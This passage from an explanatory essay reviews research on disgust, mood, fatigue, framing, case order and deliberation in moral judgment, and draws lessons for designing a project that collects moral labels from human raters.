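Early experiments seemed to support this. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on moral judgment, people hypnotized to feel disgust at a certain word judged actions more harshly when the description contained it. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues induced disgust with methods including fart spray and a disgusting film clip. They also found harsher judgments, but only among people who paid close attention to their bodily sensations.

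In the most striking study, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave each of 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water and asked how wrong various actions were. Those given the bitter drink judged the actions much more harshly. The difference from the water group was d = 1.09, where d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores are normally distributed, about 86% of the bitter group would be harsher than the average person in the water group. An effect this large would be a serious problem for anyone collecting moral labels.

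Later research found much smaller effects. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found a pooled effect of d = 0.11. At that size, about 54% of disgusted people would be harsher than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if disgust made no difference. Journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, and when they corrected for this, Landy and Goodwin found that the effect fell to −0.01.

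In *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues argued that the data supported their own findings and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusions from the meta-analysis. Landy and Goodwin (2015) defended their conclusions in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. One possible defense of the original finding is that disgust affects only some people, such as those who are highly aware of their bodies. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* tested this in two large samples totaling 1,412 people. Disgust did not make judgments harsher overall, and bodily awareness made no difference.

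The drink experiment has also had a direct replication. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 repetitions of it, with 1,137 people in total. Participants read the original six stories, including ones about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes, and rated how wrong each action was from 0 to 100. The bitter drink was rated almost 6 out of 7 for disgust on average. But the average wrongness ratings were 70.7 with the bitter drink, 68.9 with water and 71.3 with the sweet drink, fruit punch. The bitter group was slightly harsher than the water group, as the theory predicts, but the sweet-drink group was the harshest, which disgust can't explain.

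A more recent meta-analysis is more favorable to the original claim. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) reports an overall effect of 0.40 on a measure very similar to d. That figure includes studies that only compared people who are easily disgusted with people who aren't. For studies that tried to induce disgust or its opposite, the effect was 0.30. It was 0.41 for tastes, smells and other sensory methods, but only 0.05 for dirty surroundings.

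I would trust the smaller estimates more.

Landy and Goodwin included unpublished papers as well as published ones. Salvo and colleagues included only published papers, and their list doesn't contain the large replication of the drink experiment. They tested for publication bias and found no clear sign of it, but the results varied enormously from study to study, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

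The effect may not be specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In the first experiment, those with a hand in ice water judged most severely.

Even if the pooled effect of 0.11 is real, disgust can't explain much of the instability in the kidney studies. To change a rater's answers between two sessions, it would have to be present in only one of them, and people who label data at home rarely encounter the herbal bitters used to induce disgust in experiments. They are more likely to encounter disgusting material in the cases they rate, such as a gruesome case just before an ordinary one. Random ordering at least prevents the gruesome case from affecting the same ordinary case every time.

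### Mood, sleep and tired judges

In the best-known mood experiment, from 2006, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed people either a comedy clip or a dull documentary and then gave them trolley cases. Those who had watched the comedy were more likely to approve of pushing the stranger off the footbridge, but their verdicts on the switch case did not reliably change. The study had only 79 participants, and few in either group approved of pushing, so a handful of different answers would have changed the result. Nina Strohminger and colleagues later found that amusement made people more permissive, but elevation, the warm feeling of seeing someone act nobly, made them less so. A project therefore couldn't correct for mood just by asking raters how cheerful they feel.

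Tiredness is more obviously relevant to labeling work. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, tired out some students by having them name the color of a word while ignoring its meaning. The students then rated how acceptable various misdeeds were, either their own or someone else's. Students in every group except one given a memory task were more lenient toward themselves, but the gap was about 1.0 points for the tired students and 0.5 for the control group. This difference (d = 1.62, with 50 people per group) is even larger than the original result for the bitter drink, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it. The finding also concerns double standards, but most raters judge only other people.

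Sleep research suggests that tired people find moral questions harder, but gives less reason to think that they reach different verdicts. In 2007 William Killgore and colleagues kept 26 people awake for 53 hours. The participants then took longer to answer dilemmas that involved direct personal harm, and the effect on their verdicts depended on their emotional intelligence. Few raters will be that tired. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* tested a milder change, a daytime nap. People whose nap included REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, chose 14% of footbridge-type sacrifices before the nap and 11% after it. Among people who stayed awake, the share fell from 12% to 9%.

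The most famous claim about fatigue comes from a 2011 study of real decisions, in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined more than a thousand rulings on requests by Israeli prisoners, mostly for parole. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and just after each food break, and the rate fell almost to zero before the next break. Many people concluded that the rulings depended on how recently the judge had eaten.

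But the cases did not come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners were less likely to win at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. Andreas Glöckner later showed with simulations that scheduling could also produce part of the drop because favorable rulings take longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore make mostly unfavorable rulings then. Hunger or fatigue may still have had some effect, but it was probably much smaller than the drop in the original figures.

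### What a labeling project should control

A labeling project can avoid the parole study's main problem by giving each rater the cases in random order. If tired raters are harsher, this will affect all the cases about equally. If every kidney question came in the morning and every family dispute at the end of the day, the project could not separate the effect of fatigue from the differences between the cases. For the same reason, the project should record when each answer came in and vary the time of day at which raters see each kind of question. There is no good evidence here for banning evening work.

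Agreement can also be lower when raters label the same item at widely separated times. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators judged the sentiment of tweets. When all of them labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, their agreement was 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.33 lower when their labels were more than a day apart. The delay may not have caused the disagreement, because the later batches, which had the longest gaps, were also labeled under academic pressure. Annotators who work in the same minute may also influence each other. Still, a project that sees this pattern should check whether raters still understand the instructions in the same way.

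Limiting the length of sessions and offering breaks is sensible, because both are easy and tired people may get careless. None of these studies shows how long is too long, although the kidney researchers asked 60 questions at a time. A project can find its own limit by putting a few questions near the start of a session and repeating them near the end. If raters contradict themselves more in long sessions than in short ones, the long sessions should be shorter. The repeats also help identify the cause of the noise. If answers change as often within an hour as they do from one week to the next, a bad night's sleep or a bad mood that lasts all day can't be the main explanation.

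The project's money would be better spent on asking the close questions again than on checking raters' moods, surroundings or drinks. The effects of these things are small or uncertain, they will differ between raters, and many of them will average out.

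## Presenting the same case in several wordings and orders

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people, 72%, chose the certain program. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain program, and only 22% chose it. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) explains that the outcomes are the same in both descriptions, so anyone who favors the certain program in one should favor it in the other.

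A project has to vary the wording and the order of the cases to find out how each affects moral judgments. Repeating the same question would not reveal these effects.

### Writing and assigning the versions

The designers write a second version of a case that keeps the facts but changes the description. They can present an outcome as lives saved or lives lost, and an act as saving five people or killing one. They can write that a doctor withdrew a treatment or that she stopped providing it. They can also tell the story from the viewpoint of the person who acts or the person who suffers the result. Sometimes the person who describes the case has already framed it. Someone who posts about not paying a brother's tuition can write "I refused to help my brother" or "I put my children first." Language models can draft the alternatives, but they also have framing and omission biases, so people should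 check the drafts.

The order of the facts within a case can matter too. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, gave 37 students stories about everyday accidents and attempts to hurt someone, and asked how many punishment tokens, from 0 to 6, the person deserved. When the person had meant harm, the average was 3.86 if the intention came last in the story and 3.74 if the outcome did. The difference is tiny, but a project that writes every case to the same template would build it into every label. In a second experiment, which asked about both wrongness and punishment, the order of the two questions changed the punishment ratings but not the wrongness ratings.

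To counterbalance the order of the cases, the project gives each order to the same number of raters. Two cases have only two possible orders, but six have 720. With six cases, the designers can pick six orders in which each case appears once in each position, or draw a new random order for each rater. Either way, they should record the order each rater saw.

Before seeing any answers, the project's designers have to decide whether each rater sees one version of a case or several. If each rater sees only one, nobody can notice the change of wording, but the designers learn only how answers differ between the groups that saw each version. If raters see several, the designers learn which raters change their answers, although some may recognize the case and repeat their first answer. Putting the versions in different sessions makes this less likely.

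Showing related cases side by side can also change verdicts. *Moral preference reversals* reports such changes in sacrificial dilemmas, across six studies with 719 people. People rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few when they judged each act separately, but they reversed the ranking when they judged the two together.

### How many verdicts depend on the wording

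Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, studied dilemmas in which one group of people or another would die. Half of their participants read a version worded in terms of killing, and half read a version with the same outcomes worded in terms of saving. In the trolley problems, more people agreed to act when they read the saving version. A dataset that uses only the saving wording will therefore contain more outcome-based verdicts.

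McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. Where each person saw only one version, the pooled effect was d = 0.50, which means that about 69% of people who read one wording would score above the average person who read the other. But many published results were just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22, or about 59% of people. The effect of disgust disappeared after a correction for the same problem. According to a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing effects still look solid, while experiments in which a hot coffee or a dirty desk supposedly changed people's judgments have failed to replicate.

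Much of this should carry over to labeling projects. The effect was as large online as in the laboratory, so paid online raters probably show it too. It was slightly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43 compared with 0.51), but that difference could be due to chance.

A project can't tell from an effect size how many of its labels would change with the wording. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) proposed a simple estimate. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect to sell his car. Lying to a friend was judged worse by 88% of people who first read about him lying to a stranger, but by only 66% of those who read about the friend first. From the difference, she infers that 22% of people would have changed their verdict and 78% would not. Across the effects she reviewed, the average was about 80% unchanged, which she thinks is high enough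 to trust such verdicts at least initially. However, nearly all of those effects came from the order of the cases. She left out the disease problem because it asks what people would choose, not what is morally right.

McDonald and colleagues object that subtraction hides differences between people. If some raters switch toward acceptance and others switch away from it, the changes cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people on both versions and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Even people who keep their verdict may hold it less firmly under another wording, as Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?*, and a yes-or-no label can't record that.

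### What to do with raters who switch

Suppose 100 raters each see both wordings and judge whether a health minister may choose the certain program. Twenty-five accept it both times, 35 accept it only under "saved," five accept it only under "die," and 35 reject it both times. Acceptance is 60% under "saved" and 30% under "die," a difference of 30 raters, but 40 raters switched. With only those two percentages, the number who switched could be anywhere from 30 to 90, with 90 being the case where nobody accepted the program under both wordings.

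Some of the 40 raters who switched would have done so even if the wording had stayed the same. Five of the 40 accepted only under "die". If nobody finds that wording more attractive, those five switches are noise, and if noise is equally common in both directions, about five of the other switches are noise too, for a total of about ten. The project can check this by giving some raters the same wording twice.

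It then has to turn the answers into labels, and the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Accept | Reject | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two wordings | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Keep only raters who answered consistently | 42% | 58% | 40 raters dropped |
| Mark switchers as undecided | 25% | 35% | 40% |

Averaging uses every answer and works even if each rater sees only one wording, which halves the number of answers each rater gives when there are two wordings. But the average may not be the right answer, and it depends on which versions the designers happened to write. With two "saved" versions and one "die" version, it would be 50%. Many raters also change their answers with the wording, and averaging makes this look like disagreement between raters.

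If the project keeps only the consistent raters, every remaining verdict is one that stayed the same under a change that shouldn't matter. But these 60 people probably aren't typical. They are more likely to have firm views, including firm prejudices, and dropping the others removes many people who found the question hard. The 42% figure assumes that the switchers, after comparing the wordings, would split in the same way as everyone else. Acceptance would be 65% if they all accepted the program and 25% if they all rejected it.

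Marking switchers as undecided avoids guessing what they think. This is the best rule for a test set, since a model shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with a verdict that depends on one word. In training data, however, it means that 40% of the raters contribute no choice to learn from. Averaging is more defensible there if the project also keeps the original answers. The project can then show the switchers both wordings together and ask which verdict they stand by.

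### Checking that the wordings are equivalent

All these rules depend on the two versions describing the same facts. The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether they do in the disease problem. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain program in the first description and the gamble in the second. Writing "exactly 200 will live and exactly 400 will die" in both versions would remove the ambiguity.

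Describing a choice with "kill" instead of "save" may also change what people imagine is happening. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a case in which Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, which will draw it toward a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should do this, in a statement that mentioned either the five people he would save or the fisherman he would kill. A reader suggested that "killed" might make people imagine that Carl wants the fisherman dead. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the case suggests this, so anyone who imagines it has misread the case. They may be right, but a labeling project still has to deal with the misreading.

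Replacing "Jim" with "you" in a story may change more than the wording. Demaree-Cotton argues that readers can then fill in what they know about their own motives, feelings and abilities, some of which is morally relevant. The evidence that the switch matters is also inconsistent. In one study, 53% of laypeople said that Jim was obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, but only 19% said so when the story put them in his place. Among philosophers, the share rose from 9% to 36%. Horvath and Wiegmann found no reliable effect of viewpoint in either group in their larger study.

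Acts and omissions need the most care. Many people with norm-based views think that killing someone is worse than letting them die. If a man pushes a swimmer under in one version and fails to throw a rope in the other, the two versions describe different cases. Averaging the verdicts would build an outcome-based theory into the labels.

A project can test whether two versions describe the same case by showing both to a separate group of people. It can ask them how many people live and die in each version, what the person acting intends, and whether any difference between the versions should affect the verdict. If many say that a difference should affect the verdict, each version should keep its own label.

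### The order of the cases

In the best-known order effect, people approve of diverting a runaway trolley less often if they have just judged whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it, but judging the diversion first has little effect on their view of pushing the stranger.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) looked for similar effects in legal cases across five studies with 1,023 people. In one study, participants acted as judges and decided whether a hospital patient who intended to end his life could lawfully do so on the premises, so that his organs could save two other people. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of participants granted the application if they saw it first, but only 39% did if they had just judged the same application from a patient with depression. Most people refused the depressed patient in either order.

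A desire to appear consistent could explain that result, but not easily the next one, in which judging one case first pushed participants' verdicts on two cases further apart. Participants acted as jurors in the trial of starving sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one version, the captain and the mate killed a sleeping apprentice. In the other, the crew drew lots, and the captain lost. When participants judged the apprentice's case alone, 71% voted to convict, compared with 92% when they had first judged the lottery case, which they viewed more leniently.

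Perhaps the lottery made them realize that the sailors had a fairer option. If so, the order effect isn't simply a bias, because the later verdict takes account of something relevant that the earlier one missed. Troop and Lagnado tested this by having a prosecutor mention the possibility of drawing lots. The conviction rate was then 75%, not reliably higher than 71%. Either the explanation is wrong or a prosecutor's brief remark is much less vivid than a whole case.

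Counterbalancing spreads order effects evenly, but it doesn't stop the cases from influencing each other. Designers who want to know what people think of a case on its own should look at the answers from raters who saw it first. They should also keep similar cases apart, since Demaree-Cotton notes that order affects the switch case only when the preceding cases resemble it. If the verdicts on a case differ greatly by position, the designers should find out what the earlier case brought to mind before averaging the verdicts.

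### Philosophers and reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers who had judged the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen the cases in the opposite order.

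In 2015 the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tried to remove the effects in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told a random half to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. After each case, these participants had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared, and could then take as long as they liked. The others received no special instructions. Everyone judged two trolley cases and then two choices modeled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people dying.

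The instructions slowed people down. The median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds in the reflection group and 49 in the control group. But neither reflection nor training in philosophy detectably reduced the framing and order effects, although the study was large enough that it would very probably have revealed even a fairly small reduction. On the first disease-type choice, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when the options mentioned people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

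Order also affected judgments of the trolley cases. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), respondents rated diverting the trolley 3.2 on average when that case came first and 4.2 when it came after a case of pushing or dropping someone in front of the trolley (d = 0.62). Philosophers who specialized in ethics, or who claimed expertise on these very problems, were no less affected by the order than their colleagues.

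Reflection changed some verdicts. In the reflection group, 39% gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the control group. People who reflected also judged pushing and dropping more harshly. Their verdicts became more norm-based but still depended on order as much as before.

Seeing the opposite wording may do more than trying to imagine it. People's answers to the second disease-type choice, which always used the other wording, were closer to an even split. This also counts against Mandel's explanation, because "saved" and "die" should mean the same thing in the second choice as in the first. However, order no longer had the expected effect on philosophers' principles. They endorsed the doctrine of double effect 59% of the time in one order and 62% in the other, which puts the 2012 result in doubt.

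In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini questions whether the earlier experiments tested expertise. Most philosophers have known the trolley problem for years, so they should have reported the view they already held. Those who didn't may have had no settled view, or may have known theirs was unstable. In either case, their answers were not considered judgments in Rawls's sense. When another survey let professional philosophers give less definite answers about the switch case, only 47.9% plainly accepted or rejected diverting the trolley. Rini recommends asking people how confident they are, letting them say they have no settled view, and surveying them again later.

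The 2015 study partly answers this objection, because philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion showed order effects just as large. But they said so after judging the cases, and may have been wrong about having one. Rini's suggestions are still useful for labeling. She cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order had less effect on ordinary people's verdicts when they were highly confident, so a project could use confidence ratings to choose which labels to check in another order.

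Horvath and Wiegmann later tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In separate analyses of each kind, only the disease-type wording clearly affected the philosophers, while laypeople were also sensitive to whether the shark case mentioned saving or killing. Across all five, however, framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was too small to be reliable. A project that hired moral philosophers as raters would still have to vary the wording.

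## Asking raters to take longer and think harder

The simplest way to make raters take longer is to disable the answer buttons for a while. In one experiment from *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), half the participants had to wait 35 seconds before they could judge a moral dilemma, while the other half had to answer within 35 seconds.

A project can tell raters to consider each case carefully and take their time. Some researchers start with reasoning puzzles instead, hoping that people will stay reflective when they turn to the moral cases. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Researchers can also ask for two verdicts on each case, one given as fast as possible and one after some thought, to see who changes their answer.

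Experimenters also study deliberation by obstructing it with deadlines or cognitive load. Cognitive load is a second task that takes up some of the person's attention, such as remembering a pattern of dots while judging a case. No labeling project would impose one on purpose, but a rater who watches television while working is also under cognitive load.

### The dual-process account

Most of these experiments test a theory by the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene. As Rehren (2024) explains in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Greene distinguishes quick, effortless and unconscious mental processes from slow, effortful and conscious ones. The thought of pushing a stranger off a footbridge sets off a strong automatic reaction against it, which most people follow. The thought of diverting a trolley with a switch sets off a weak reaction or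 none, so more people compare the number of deaths and approve. The theory therefore predicts that deliberation leads to more outcome-based verdicts, and that time pressure and cognitive load lead to more norm-based ones. If that is right, slowing raters down will also make a project's labels more utilitarian.

The early evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. In 2001 Greene and colleagues found that people were slow to approve of harms like the push, as if they first had to overcome a reaction against it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a critique of the dual-process account, describes a later analysis in which this pattern disappeared after the removal of a few dilemmas where almost nobody approved of the harm. In 2008 Greene's team had 82 people judge dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for a 5. The extra task slowed outcome-based verdicts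 by about three-quarters of a second but didn't make them less common. Labeling projects train models on verdicts, not response times, so this result gives them no reason to expect different labels from asking raters to think harder.

### The effect on verdicts

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, found more direct support. People who solved puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem before judging dilemmas gave more outcome-based verdicts. But FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the result, one of which had 298 participants, compared with 92 in the original experiment. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, researchers have tended to cite the studies that fit the theory, which makes the evidence look more consistent than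 it is.

Rehren's meta-analysis combined 44 articles reporting 68 studies, with 14,003 participants. The studies tried to change how much people deliberated by using delays and deadlines, cognitive load, instructions and puzzles, or attempts to exhaust people beforehand. The pooled effect was g = 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.12. Like d, g measures the gap between two group averages, but it adjusts for small samples. A positive value here means people who deliberated more gave more outcome-based verdicts.

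With an effect of 0.06, only about 52% of the people who deliberated more would judge more by outcomes than the average person who deliberated less. On a case that splits raters evenly, this would shift the result by two or three percentage points, or by about five at the top of the interval.

Selective publication may explain even this small effect. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, so some should have found the opposite of what Greene predicted, but Rehren found almost none in print. One standard correction fills in the results that seem to be missing and reduces the estimate to −0.02. Another uses the relationship between the studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gives −0.11, which would mean deliberation makes verdicts slightly more norm-based. That method tends to overcorrect, so Rehren thinks it may be better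 to read its result as no effect.

More than 80% of the variation in the results also reflected real differences rather than chance, and nearly all of that was between results from the same study. An average near zero can therefore hide effects in opposite directions. This happened when Tinghög and colleagues gave 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States four dilemmas. Two were the switch and footbridge cases. In the third, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the fourth, passengers in a sinking lifeboat can save themselves by throwing overboard an injured person who will die anyway. The table shows how many people approved of the sacrifice.

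| Case | Answered within 35 seconds | Waited at least 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference on the footbridge case, where approval fell from 25% to 15% with extra time. Greene's theory predicts that extra time should raise approval most on that case, because the automatic reaction is strongest there. Approval rose slightly on the lifeboat case, perhaps because people with more time noticed that the victim would die anyway. Hurried participants may also have misread the dilemmas, in which case the results partly reflect reading comprehension.

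Cognitive load can also have the wrong effect. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments*, Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025) asked 102 students whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. Students who had to remember a complicated pattern of dots were more willing to sacrifice the one than those who had to remember a simple pattern. When the students instead had to decide whether to stop someone else from making the sacrifice, the load made no difference.

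The best remaining evidence for Greene's prediction comes from studies that confirmed their technique had worked, for example by checking that people took longer. Their average effect was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21, but this was not reliably higher than the average for the other studies. Studies that combined several techniques should have had the strongest effect, but their average was −0.09.

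Experiments in which people answer twice suggest why the overall effect is so small. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for a quick verdict and then a second one after more careful thought. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74% of the pairs of verdicts were outcome-based both times and 10% were norm-based both times. Another 11% changed from norm-based to outcome-based, which leaves about 5% that changed the other way. Deliberation therefore raised the share of outcome-based verdicts only from about 79% to 85%. Most people who ended with an outcome-based verdict had started with one, presumably because it doesn't take long to see that five deaths are worse than one. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* argues more generally that there is no good reason to think some answers are available only to slow thinking.

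Some of the 16% may have changed their answers without thinking of anything new. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated similar dilemmas after a week, 14% of verdicts changed sides, though nobody had told people to reconsider. But people who have just given one answer may stick with it to appear consistent, so asking twice in a row could hide some effects of deliberation.

People who are good at reasoning seem to favor outcome-based verdicts. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, found this across eight studies with 4,204 people. But a difference between people doesn't show that any of them would change their verdict if they thought for longer. The finding matters more for recruitment, because a project that selects raters by their scores on reasoning puzzles will probably get more outcome-based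 labels, even if it gives everyone the same amount of time.

### What an outcome-based verdict reveals

Even a large shift toward outcome-based verdicts would be hard to interpret, because a verdict doesn't show how someone reached it. Quinlan and Cohen argue that researchers who infer the reasoning from the verdict make three assumptions: that people use only two kinds of moral reasoning, that each kind always favors the same option, and that people never make mistakes in applying them. If half of the raters approve of diverting the trolley, perhaps those raters counted lives and the others followed a rule, but the raters would also split evenly if they all guessed.

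Some researchers try to separate the two concerns with a method called process dissociation. They add cases in which the harmful act would do more harm than it prevents, so that both a concern for outcomes and a norm against harming people count against it. They then calculate two numbers for each person:

U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

R₁ is the share of the added cases in which the person rejects the harmful act, and R₂ is the same share for ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. U is meant to measure concern for outcomes, and D respect for norms. Someone who rejects the act in 90% of the added cases and 50% of the ordinary ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. Rehren found 12 usable studies of this kind, with 2,577 participants. Deliberation raised U by an average of 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, so this method doesn't clearly support Greene's prediction either.

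Quinlan and Cohen object that process dissociation does not account for slips. Suppose a rater cares only about outcomes but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. She will reject the harmful act in 90% of the added cases and 10% of the ordinary ones, which gives her a U of 0.8 and a D of 0.5. She appears to have considerable respect for norms, although she has none. If deliberation reduces her slips to 5%, her U rises to 0.9, and a project could easily mistake her greater accuracy for a more utilitarian outlook.

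People may also approve of sacrificing someone for reasons other than concern for everyone's welfare. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, compared people's verdicts on footbridge-type cases with their other attitudes in four online studies. In the first study, people who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire (r = 0.29) and were more tolerant of business misconduct such as padding an expense account (r = 0.25). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. In the second study, people who approved of more sacrifices said they would give slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to help people in poor countries (r = −0.12).

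The fourth study measured impartial concern directly, with questions such as whether it is wrong to buy a car instead of giving the money to disaster victims. The answers were unrelated to people's verdicts on sacrifices (r = −0.04). All these correlations are modest, and the link with psychopathy did not appear in the third study, so we shouldn't conclude that people who approve of the push are usually callous. But if a technique raises approval of the push, the project can't assume that its raters have become more impartial.

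### Whether deliberated verdicts are more correct

Greene thinks that deliberation has an advantage on some moral questions. In a 2014 article, he compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings (gut reactions) and a manual mode (conscious reasoning). Gut reactions work well in situations for which evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us. He thinks it would be a miracle if they also worked well on unfamiliar problems, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning for those. By this standard, raters should distrust their first reaction to a driverless car's choice of victims more than their first reaction to someone who won't help a brother. But reasoning about an unfamiliar problem also has to start from some view of what matters, and critics can argue that this view comes from the same gut reactions.

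The philosopher Selim Berker criticized an earlier version of Greene's argument in 2009. He argued that to show the reaction against the push is mistaken, we have to assume that the physical closeness of the harm is morally irrelevant. That assumption is a moral judgment, and anyone who accepts it can already dismiss the reaction without knowing which mental process produced it. Berker concluded that the psychology adds nothing to the argument.

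Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise but thinks that psychology can still help, because people often don't know what influences their verdicts. Jurors might sincerely deny that a defendant's race affects their decisions until a study shows that it does, and they don't need a controversial moral theory to see the problem. This reply works well for influences that nearly everyone rejects, but it doesn't settle the footbridge case, because many people who learn what influences their verdict will say that it matters whether we use someone's body to stop a trolley.

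Peter Railton, another philosopher, doubts that quick reactions are as inflexible as a camera's automatic settings. A feeling can come from long experience, as when a nurse senses that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Similarly, someone who recoils from pushing the stranger may have learned that violent plans usually go wrong and that people willing to carry them out are dangerous. If Railton is right, asking raters to override their first reactions may throw away knowledge. But people can also learn prejudices from experience, which is presumably how Rachael came to feel that she should hire the white applicant.

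Tinghög and colleagues also tested the effect of extra time on a question with a known answer. In a separate session, they asked people to choose between two bowls of jellybeans, with a prize for drawing a colored one. The large bowl held 100 beans, 9 of them colored, and the small bowl held 10 beans, 1 of them colored, so the small bowl gave a better chance of winning. When people had to answer within seven seconds, 33.8% chose the large bowl, compared with 18.3% when they had to wait at least 20 seconds.

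More time clearly helped people work out the odds, but it had no clear overall effect on verdicts about the four dilemmas, probably because these dilemmas contain very little to work out. Everyone can compare five deaths with one, and people who disagree about the push aren't disagreeing about arithmetic. The jellybean result is therefore a good reason to give raters more time when a moral question depends on complicated facts, but not to prefer slow verdicts on the footbridge case.

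### Evidence from other moral questions

Most of this research uses sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren's database search found 24 suitable articles that used them and only six articles on the effect of deliberation that used other materials. The dilemmas also may not measure what researchers intended. Five professional philosophers examined a widely used set and thought fewer than half of its cases involved a choice between utilitarian and deontological options.

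Imaginary choices can also differ from real ones. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which people could press a button to divert an electric shock from five mice to one. Of the people who only read about the choice, 34% declined to divert the shock, compared with 16% of those who believed they faced a working shock machine and live mice.

The effect of deliberation can depend on what people think about. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, had people play a game in which they could pay to punish a partner who had failed to cooperate. Players who had cooperated themselves punished uncooperative partners less often under time pressure and more often after pauses to think. But they punished less when the researchers told them to think about their own interests than when they told them to think about fairness. Ng, Luke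 and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms however long they took. If a project suggests what raters should think about, instead of telling them to "think carefully" and leaving the subject to them, it may be choosing which way their judgments change.

None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot replies. A rater comparing two long replies about paying for a brother's graduate school can miss many more details than someone reading a trolley case. Extra time might therefore change the rater's labels more, but we can't infer from the trolley experiments in which direction.

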